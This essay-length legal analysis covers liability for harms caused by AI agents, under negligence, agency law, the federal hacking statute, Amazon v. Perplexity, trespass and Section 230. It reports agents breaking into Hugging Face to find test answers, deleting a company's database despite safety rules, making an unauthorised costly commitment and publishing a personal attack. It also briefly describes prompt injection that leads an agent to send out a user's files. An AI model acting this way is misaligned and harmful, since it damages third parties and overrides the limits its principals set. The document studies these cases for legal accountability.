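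Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes reject claims that it was careless to make a product at all. But he thinks judges protect ordinary driving because society accepts its risks, and that society has not accepted the release of AI systems with dangerous behaviour that nobody can predict. A developer that called such behaviour impossible to prevent would be admitting that it released the system anyway, which could lead to punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence against a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour. In the suit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI instead said that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

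Ramakrishnan is right that the cases allow such a claim, but they help plaintiffs most when the danger is large. The woman in *Bolton* lost because balls rarely left the cricket ground. Many agents are widely useful and seldom cause serious harm. A jury would probably think it reasonable to release one of them, and the rare victim of an unforeseen failure would go uncompensated. Weil's argument still holds for that victim.

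However, there are fewer such victims than his description suggests, because some precautions work even when nobody can predict what an agent will do. A company can require approval for deletions without knowing why a model might delete a database, and it can disconnect a test network from the internet without predicting a break-in. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed, so a jury would have to decide whether it took enough care.

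Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, says in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, both the makers and the users of agents must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Reasonable care does not eliminate road accidents either. In both settings, negligence law leaves the remaining losses with the victims, and the case for treating agents differently depends on how large those losses turn out to be.

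Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. If he is right, victims will have to rely on negligence unless legislatures change the rule.

### Does liability discourage testing?

Whether a developer was careless depends partly on what it knew, which gives it a reason not to investigate the dangers of its product. Ramakrishnan points to litigation over toxic substances, where manufacturers had the same incentive. A company that investigates a danger can show the jury its diligence, but it also creates evidence that its product could cause the harm and that it knew this beforehand. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages.

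Regulators can require tests or disclosure from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, which partly offsets this incentive. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI in the United States. The California and New York laws are a start, but they apply only to the largest developers.

The way a company releases a model can also affect what evidence is available. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what users do. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, a victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The requirement to prove causation therefore creates an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that choosing the riskier form without good reason was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would remove this offset without solving the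 original problem, since evidence of fault would still lead to punitive damages.

Developers do not always avoid looking for evidence that could help a future plaintiff. Anthropic searched its own test runs and published what it found. But it did so after OpenAI's disclosure, when public attention was already on such tests, and a smaller company without that attention could decide that it was safer not to look. This is a good argument for requiring tests by law. It is a weak argument for abolishing liability, because a company with neither liability nor required tests would have even less reason to test.

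### A malfunction rule and a wider duty

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for AI developers but change it in two ways, one of which makes carelessness easier to prove. Courts already use a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that normally would not happen without it. He proposes a similar rule for AI models that behave in a clearly flawed way. The victim could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness, and the developer could still try to show that it took reasonable care. A stronger version would put the burden of proof on the developer.

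Courts would need to define "malfunction". Ramakrishnan suggests that the term could cover conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, conduct that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or conduct that goes against the developer's specific intentions. Courts could also leave the term open at first, as they once did with "defect" in product cases.

Breaking into Hugging Face would probably qualify on any of these definitions. Deleting PocketOS's database might not resemble a crime, since a clumsy employee could do the same thing, but it broke the written safety rules. An agent that misread one figure on an invoice would not qualify. The tests run by the security firm Irregular would cause more argument, because the developers wanted the models to attack a company, but only a fictional one.

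Unlike the malfunction doctrine in product liability, this rule would cover agents that a developer never sold. It would also make suits cheaper. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of outrageous behaviour could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the cost of finding it lowers their settlements and may deter them from suing. Lior made a similar point about inference to Axios, giving the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light: "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability."

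One objection is that victims would have less reason to investigate what the developer did, so the public would learn less about dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be wrong to burden people with good claims in order to inform the public. He adds that the prospect of punitive damages already gives victims a reason to investigate. Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week to release its model before a competitor's.

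His other change deals with harms for which negligence law usually recognizes no duty. Suppose a developer's carelessness results in an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer has lost only money, and the duty to protect others from purely financial loss or emotional distress applies only in narrow circumstances. Neither the developer nor anyone else would have to pay. If a human salesman had told the same lies, the customer could have sued him for fraud.

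Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Alternatively, the duty could cover behaviour that violates clear safety expectations. Either way, the developer would be liable only if it had been careless. Limiting the duty to serious wrongdoing is sensible, because a general duty to prevent financial loss could expose a developer to claims over every poor recommendation its agents made. Courts would also have to apply the duty to agents that a developer runs itself but hasn't released. Otherwise, a developer's own sales agent could cheat customers without anyone owing them compensation.

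The comparison with a human wrongdoer is hard to apply to fraud, which requires a person to know that a statement is false and to intend to deceive. A court would have to decide what a model's words and actions would have amounted to if a person had said and done the same things, and what that person would have known.

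## Can an agent's acts and intentions be attributed to the company or person behind it?

A victim suing for negligence has to identify a careless human decision. But when an employee causes the harm, the company is liable for the employee's wrong even if it chose, trained and supervised him carefully. This is vicarious liability, also called respondeat superior when it applies to employers. If this rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face would have to show only that the agents did something wrongful while doing OpenAI's work, not what OpenAI's staff should have done in the weeks before the break-in.

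### Employees, legal agents and tools

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The most familiar example is an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 guide to agency law, makes an employer liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver's employer is liable if he hits a cyclist on his route, but probably not if he hits one after taking the van to the beach for the weekend. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes another rule, which makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongs if they fall within the agent's actual authority or if the principal later ratified (approved) them.

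Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness in hiring or supervising someone, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. Those claims are a form of negligence and need no special rule for AI, because a court can decide whether a company carelessly gave a job to an unfit agent without deciding what sort of thing the agent is.

Vicarious liability does require that decision, and a comment in the Restatement is unfavorable to the victim. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. A malfunction therefore has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other tool, even if nobody anticipated it. The comment describes only the present, so courts have some room to depart from it. For now, a company cannot blame its program, but it also cannot be vicariously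 liable for what the program does, because a tool cannot commit a tort.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) adds a second obstacle, which is less serious than the agent's legal status. An employer's liability depends on its ability to control the employee, and a company has less control over an agent that adapts its own behaviour. The company could then profit from the agent's work but cite its independence to avoid liability when something went wrong. However, courts need only find that the principal could have exercised control, and human employees also interpret their instructions in unexpected ways. A company can switch off an agent more easily than it can restrain an employee.

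### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law has already dealt with this difficulty. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise keeps a contract valid when an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

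The federal proviso does not specify when an action is attributable. *Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, recounts a case that shows why this matters. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

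American statutes might not govern a Swiss deal, but under similar rules Heyneman could not avoid the contract merely because he never read it. He would have to argue that he had not authorized it. The organizers could reply that he gave the agent the appearance of authority by letting it write to strangers on his behalf, much as they could if he had used a human go-between. The model law lets a person undo some mistakes, such as ordering 100 chairs instead of 10, but only those the person makes while dealing with another party's program, and here Heyneman's own agent made the mistake.

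These statutes do not cover torts. Under them, an agent can commit a company to buying a thousand chairs even if no one reads the order, but if the agent also wipes the supplier's database while placing it, no comparable statute makes the deletion the company's act.

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring program

Two well-known rulings do not rest on vicarious liability for what a program did, though they may seem to have settled that companies are responsible for their AI.

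After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

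The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because the airline itself was negligent, the tribunal did not need to find that the chatbot had wronged anyone. The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada, but it is useful against any company that tries the same defence.

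In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a job applicant is suing the maker of software that screens candidates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him, once in the middle of the night and within an hour of his applying. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him sue Workday for discrimination on the theory that it was an "agent" of those employers, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished Workday from suppliers of simpler tools such as spreadsheets, which take no part in deciding whom to hire.

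The agent in that ruling is Workday, which as a company can be a legal agent, while its software is still a tool. Mobley also relies on federal discrimination statutes, whose definition of an employer can include its agents, so the ruling does not apply to someone whose server an AI agent has attacked. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. That order did not decide whether the software discriminated.

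### What would the agent's wrong be?

Several scholars would avoid the tool rule by judging an AI system's act as if a person had done it. Anat Lior proposed the employee analogy in a 2020 article. Ramakrishnan describes such proposals as making users and developers vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if the system were a legal person.

Intentional wrongs are the easier case. Some scholars doubt that AI systems can have intentions, but Ramakrishnan argues that an agent that pursues ends to serve its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. If an agent hired a hitman, a court would have little trouble identifying the tort a human would have committed by doing the same.

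Careless acts are much harder to judge. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis may never have weighed the risks, which leaves a jury no reasoning to call unreasonable. A court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But once nearly all competent doctors use the model, the two rates will be the same, and the model can never be negligent by that measure. For other tasks, there may be no human group to compare it with. Ramakrishnan imagines a general assistant that runs a house and burns it down. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but he sees no principled way to choose between those with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same job.

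Ramakrishnan also objects that limiting liability to acts within the scope of employment would leave gaps. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the fraud does not serve the user's purposes. He argues that a developer cannot be the principal of a model that strangers have downloaded, and compares the developer to a charity that trains a young man for work and is not liable when the man later commits a tort for someone else.

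Vicarious liability would also depend on details that have little to do with fault. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might call it negligent and make the developer pay. If it took the answer from a faulty database that the developer had connected to it, the chatbot may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape this form of liability even though it supplied the bad information.

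A developer might limit misuse of a dangerous hacking ability by training its model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking customers' identities and giving only approved people a version that complies. If the developer is liable for its model's carelessness, the second option is legally riskier because that version will obey requests that look suspicious. The rule could therefore give the developer a reason to choose refusals even if identity checks would prevent as much misuse or more.

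Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability for an agent's "intentional" wrongs has one advantage. A shop might put an agent in charge of stopping thieves, and the agent might lock the doors on an innocent customer. Most courts do not let people sue for negligently caused false imprisonment, so the customer may have no claim against a developer that failed to test the agent. Vicarious liability would provide a claim. Ramakrishnan still prefers to widen the duty of care, partly because a careless testing firm or data supplier could never plausibly be the agent's principal.

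His objections are most persuasive where customers or strangers run the developer's model, and less so where a company uses an agent in its own business. The company then sets the task, controls the agent and takes the profit, much as an employer does. Courts could avoid the problem of artificial carelessness by limiting the rule to acts that would be intentional wrongs if an employee did them. This rule would cover a developer's own unreleased agents, which product liability does not, and victims would not have to prove carelessness.

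### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao would use the law of employees and contractors to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. *Acting with AI* borrows its framework from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action through plans that fit together. Yao argues that users treat AI systems as if they shared plans with them, and that harm often follows when the plans diverge, but does not claim that the systems really share plans with people.

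The framework sorts each harmful step into one of three types:

- In tool use, a person controls the software step by step, and ordinary product rules apply.
- In joint planning, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out.
- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another one that the user never saw.

A log of the interaction would show which type applies. A court would look for a human goal, a chain of steps linking that goal to the harmful act, the agent's permissions, and any irreversible or legally important step the agent took without confirmation.

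When a person and an agent plan jointly and the agent chooses the means, Yao uses the rule on independent contractors. Someone who orders a result and leaves the method to a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Heyneman controlled the goal but not the negotiation, so the framework would place responsibility on whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such commitments with no spending limit or approval step. He might share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to pay. When a person follows an agent's advice, as lawyers did when they filed cases invented by ChatGPT, the outcome depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the person checked the advice.

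Yao applies the old distinction between a detour and a frolic to drift. An employer remains liable when an employee strays slightly from his work (a detour), but not when the employee abandons it for purposes of his own (a frolic). Under this approach, when an agent goes on a "computational frolic", the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The treatment of users is sensible, but the treatment of developers has gaps. A victim can sue a contractor, or an employee acting outside the scope of the job, but cannot sue an AI agent, and so must rely entirely on the claim against the developer. That is a product claim with the usual limits, so it would not help someone harmed by an agent that a developer kept for its own use.

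Drift may also be rarer than it sounds. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the tests they had been set, and PocketOS's coding tool deleted the database during a programming task. Both used outrageous means to do their assigned work. Under the framework's sorting rule, a harmful step that connects to the assigned goal is joint planning rather than drift. An employee who did the same thing would arguably have been trying to serve the employer, which is the usual test for scope of employment. If the law allowed the employee analogy, it would therefore cover many of the worst agent cases.

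Some cases involve both types. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, and did not read the post before it appeared. The operator set the goal, but Yao thinks the agent drifted when it responded to a rejection by attacking a person. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

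### Legal duties for the agent itself

Another way to supply the missing wrong is to give agents legal duties. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Ramakrishnan and three co-authors, proposes this and argues that agents should be designed to obey core parts of the law. An agent could have duties without having rights, property or full legal personality. If it broke into a server, it would have broken the law, and a court could then consider who should be held responsible.

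A legal duty on an agent is of little use by itself, because the agent cannot pay damages or go to prison. The proposal also needs a rule that makes a person or company responsible. Courts could apply that rule without first declaring that software has duties, by asking what the act would have been if a human had done it. The stronger reason to recognize the duty is that it would give developers a clear standard to train towards and prevent a company from arguing that its agent broke no law.

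*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that each capable agent operate through a limited-liability company, which the paper calls an A-corp. The law might eventually require this before anyone deployed such an agent. A victim would then have a company to sue, and existing doctrines could make its owners pay in some cases. The paper argues that when nobody could practicably have prevented the harm, punishing the human owner deters nothing, so the law should aim its incentives at the agent.

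The obvious risk is that a developer could place a dangerous agent in a company with a few thousand dollars and avoid liability for a loss of millions. The paper accepts that courts may need to hold owners personally liable more often, and that legislators could remove limited liability. Unless the company has a minimum level of funds or insurance, victims would probably do better under ordinary negligence law, where the developer's own assets are at stake.

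### The hacking statute and the missing intention

Even if a company answers for its agent's acts, many laws also require a particular state of mind. The most important example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond what the authorization allows, and obtaining information from it. For some of the Act's other offences, which concern damage, the access must be intentional but the damage can be reckless or even unintentional.

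Victims can sue under the Act as well as report a crime. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a civil claim for obtaining information requires the same intentional access, plus a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

If an engineer deliberately breaks into a competitor's server, within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit, federal law normally treats the engineer's criminal intention as the company's. An AI agent may break into the same server after writing in its reasoning that the server belongs to someone else. Since the agent is a tool, that reasoning is only evidence of how the tool behaved. A company that replaces the engineer with an agent therefore faces less risk of liability under the Act for the same intrusion.

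Prosecutors and victims can sometimes rely on willful blindness, which counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said recklessness and negligence are not enough.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. In the first, a user orders a break-in. The agent is an instrument, like any other hacking program, and the user's intention satisfies the Act's intent requirement. A June 2026 executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritize such cases, though it created no new offence.

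A user may instead give an agent a vague goal, such as finding a competitor's prices, and the agent may break into the competitor's server to get them. The law firm suggests that a court might consider whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. That would stretch the Act considerably, because foreseeability is the test for carelessness. Willful blindness is the more realistic argument. It would apply to a manager who strongly suspected that the agent was hacking and told staff not to show him the logs, but not to one who never considered the possibility.

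The agent may also break in when nobody intended or expected it to. Alston & Bird thinks intent would then be difficult to prove, unless the operator had ignored earlier incidents, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent excessive permissions. The reduced safeguards and early warning signs at OpenAI would therefore interest a prosecutor. They show that the company took a risk, but they are weak evidence that anyone there wanted a break-in or believed one was happening. Courts also disagree about whether a company knows something when several employees each know only part of it.

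In Irregular's tests, people did order an attack, but only on a fictional network that they were entitled to attack. If the Act requires an intention to gain access without authorization, an honest mistake about the target is a good defence.

The gap could widen if agents start to hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), which deals mainly with UK law, describes a hypothetical agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and pays freelancers to carry out parts of a crime. The freelancers may not know they are helping with a crime, the user never asked for it, and the agent has no guilty mind in law. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for commonly known risks and making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He rejects holding the agent itself responsible.

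Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that criminal law has a place in dealing with AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he said the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking and other laws in some cases. He considered the common law flexible enough to apply to AI and pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would amend the hacking statute.

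### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents and the federal hacking statute is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep AI agents out of its store, but the assistant kept shopping there without identifying itself. Amazon's lawyer complained of covert intrusion in a letter of 31 October 2025, and Amazon sued a few days later under the federal statute and California's equivalent.

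The users had let the assistant into their own accounts, so the trial court had to decide whether their permission or Amazon's mattered. On 9 March 2026 it barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court treated Amazon's refusal as decisive, although its customers had given permission. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported that view by holding that a website could shut out a company even though users had shared their passwords with that company. About a week after the trial court's order, the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

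On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took that to mean a person. They concluded that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then found that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, because Comet runs on the customer's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

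The court rejected the California claim for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly. It said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court also did not rule out that a developer could itself gain access by controlling its agent closely enough. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the result might differ for an agent that contacts other companies' servers directly.

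On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon changed its approach there on 21 September, filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

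The ruling helps developers whose agents run on a customer's machine, but it moves the risk to the customers. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, writing on the blog that carried McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers themselves. He also suggests that a developer may become the legally responsible party if it does enough to help, though nobody knows how much help is enough.

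The same reasoning is much less favorable to a developer that runs its own agents. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, no customer was using them. If an agent is a tool and the person using it gains the access, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the one who gained it. Hugging Face could therefore satisfy the part of the Act that defeated Amazon. It would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which Amazon could do easily because Comet's users wanted to visit the store.

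### Do trespass and conversion avoid the problem?

Two older torts protect property even when the defendant did not know the interference was wrong. Trespass to chattels is intentional interference with someone else's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers. Conversion covers interference so serious that the defendant should pay the property's full value. Both require only that the defendant intended the act that interfered. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), an Illinois court held hunters liable for killing a dog that they had honestly mistaken for a wolf.

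This matters when people ordered an attack and the agent hit the wrong target. The company whose name matched Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target could argue that the testers were like the hunters, who meant to shoot but mistook their target. The testers would reply that they had aimed at an isolated network and the agent chose another target. On the tool view, however, they cannot blame the agent's choice as they could another person's act. The company's argument is untested, but it is stronger than a claim under the hacking statute, where an honest mistake may be a complete defence.

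Courts have also held companies responsible for automated visits to websites without considering what the program intended. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using programs to collect auction listings from eBay. The company had deliberately sent them after eBay objected, so its own intention was clear.

A trespass claim requires the victim to show some actual harm to the property or its use. California's highest court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass because they neither damaged nor slowed the company's computers. An agent that forces its victim to shut down and rebuild servers probably causes enough harm, but one that only reads a few files may not. Conversion once protected only physical things, but New York's highest court extended it to electronic records in 2007. Courts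 are more likely to accept a conversion claim when the owner has lost the data than when someone has only copied it.

Neither tort helps when nobody intended the interference. Tort law counts a result as intended if the defendant wanted it or knew that it was substantially certain to happen. A developer might know that, across a million tasks, some agent will break into something. The Restatement warns against treating such statistical knowledge as intent, because a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people. The victim would have to show that the developer knew interference with a particular target, or a small group of them, was substantially certain.

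If a human contractor had knowingly deleted PocketOS's database without permission, the contractor would have committed conversion in a state that protects electronic data, and the contractor's employer would probably have had to pay. The agent issued the same command, but the law treats it as a tool that went wrong, and no person meant to delete anything. PocketOS therefore has to rely on its contracts or prove that a product was defective or that someone was careless.

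## Does Section 230 protect the provider of an agent?

Even a victim who can prove a defect or carelessness may face a defence under Section 230. Congress wrote the law for websites, and it defeats many claims against online services, however careless the service was. But it protects companies that carry other people's words, so it doesn't fit well when an agent writes new text or takes actions, which is most of what agents do.

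### The text and the test

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded a year later with Section 230. Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

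*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) protects a website only for information provided by "another" information content provider, which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and a website that helps to write a post can lose its protection for that post.

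The Ninth Circuit set out a three-part test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A defendant has the defence only if:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information
- someone else provided that information.

A company that hosts an agent for many customers should meet the first part easily, because the statute covers software that lets many users reach a server, including tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Coverage is less certain for software that runs entirely on one customer's machine. Providers of agents will have more difficulty meeting the other two parts.

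Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. On 10 August 2026, in litigation over social media and children, the Ninth Circuit also ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early will therefore usually have to litigate the rest of the case before it can appeal. Mike Masnick attacked the ruling in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026).

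### Four limits

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) concerned a site that matched people looking for rooms with people who had spare ones. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to choose which listings to show them. Housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The Ninth Circuit denied Section 230 protection for the compulsory questions and the filtering, but protected the site for whatever subscribers typed in an open comments box. Under the court's test, a site is a co-developer of unlawful content if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality.

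The judges said that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but one who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting loses it. Roommates.com eventually won because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that Snap had designed Snapchat's speed filter carelessly. The Ninth Circuit held that this claim treated Snap as the maker of a product, not as a publisher, because it did not depend on what any user's message said. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view of Instagram's design features on 10 April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

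In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), Santa Monica had barred rental platforms from completing bookings for homes that were not on its register. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that this would force them to police their listings. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the rule applied to transactions and left the platforms free to display any listing. They would have to check incoming booking requests against the register, but those requests were never public. The court also held that Section 230 does not apply to a dispute just because third-party content was one of its causes.

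*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) goes furthest and is the most disputed. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) cites courts that have rejected this approach, including a New York appeals court in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which warned that it would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability for what their users post.

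### The first ruling on generated text

On 24 March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California applied Section 230 to text that generative AI had produced. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which showed well-known investors apparently offering tips. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes and illustrates advertisements.

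Meta argued that its AI advertising tool was neutral and that the scammers had supplied the content. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, describes evidence to the contrary. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10 per cent a week, it produced several, some of which promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". The journalist had not written those words, and Judge Seeborg concluded that "it was all Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

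The same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had shown the scammers' advertisements to more people, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the two rulings together may mean Section 230 protects output that repeats a source or a user word for word, but not anything new that the model adds.

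The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the case was about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Two more suits failed for the same reason in July.

*Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and it binds no other court. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated output. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think the ruling went further than it needed to. Seeborg could have said that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements, but he treated Meta as their creator. A contributor may be liable only if it knew about the fraud, but a creator can be directly liable under some laws without proof of knowledge or intent. The lawyers also argue that a generative tool is neutral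 because it works the same way whatever the user's purpose. That argument is stronger for a spelling checker than for a tool that adds false promises of its own.

### Four acts by an agent

| What the agent does | Who provided the content? | Does the claim treat the company as a publisher? | Is the defence arguable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a false statement | The company, at least in part | Yes | Weakly |
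| Repeats a third party's text | The third party | Yes | Strongly |
| Obeys a malicious instruction on a web page | An attacker | Usually not | Weakly |
| Makes a purchase or deletes a file | No one's content is at issue | No | No |

Suppose a user asks an agent to research a builder, and it emails the user's neighbours to say, falsely, that the builder has a conviction for fraud. The company behind the agent could claim Section 230 protection by arguing that the user created the email by asking for the research, or that the model only recombined training data written by other people. The first argument gets weaker as the agent becomes more independent, because a user who gives only a goal supplies very little of the wording. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* calls the second difficult to sustain where the model writes something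 new instead of reproducing a particular source.

The website where an agent posts a false statement has a much stronger Section 230 defense than the agent's provider. For example, when a coding agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer, a company that only hosted the blog could argue that someone else had provided the post. If that argument succeeded, Section 230 would bar the maintainer's claim against the host, leaving claims against the agent's operator or developer.

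**Repeating someone else's text.** The defence is strongest when an agent works much like a search engine, as when it collects reviews of the builder and quotes a false one. A judge in the Third Circuit could still rely on *Anderson* to treat the agent's choice of review as the company's own speech. But that court suggested that TikTok might have had a stronger defence if the girl had found the video by searching for it, and an agent that answers a specific request is closer to a search engine than to a feed of unrequested videos.

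Summaries are a harder case, even though courts have long let editors shorten what others write. The statute's mention of tools that "digest" content helps a company show that it runs the kind of service the statute covers, but it does not settle who created the summary. If the builder was acquitted and the agent reports a conviction, the agent has reversed the meaning of its source, as an editor would by removing the word "not".

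**Following a malicious instruction.** If an attacker hides a command on a web page, an agent that reads the page may send its user's files to the attacker. The victim's complaint is that the company built an agent that follows strangers' instructions. Although a third party wrote the command, this is a claim about the agent's design, as in *Lemmon*, and not about publishing the command.

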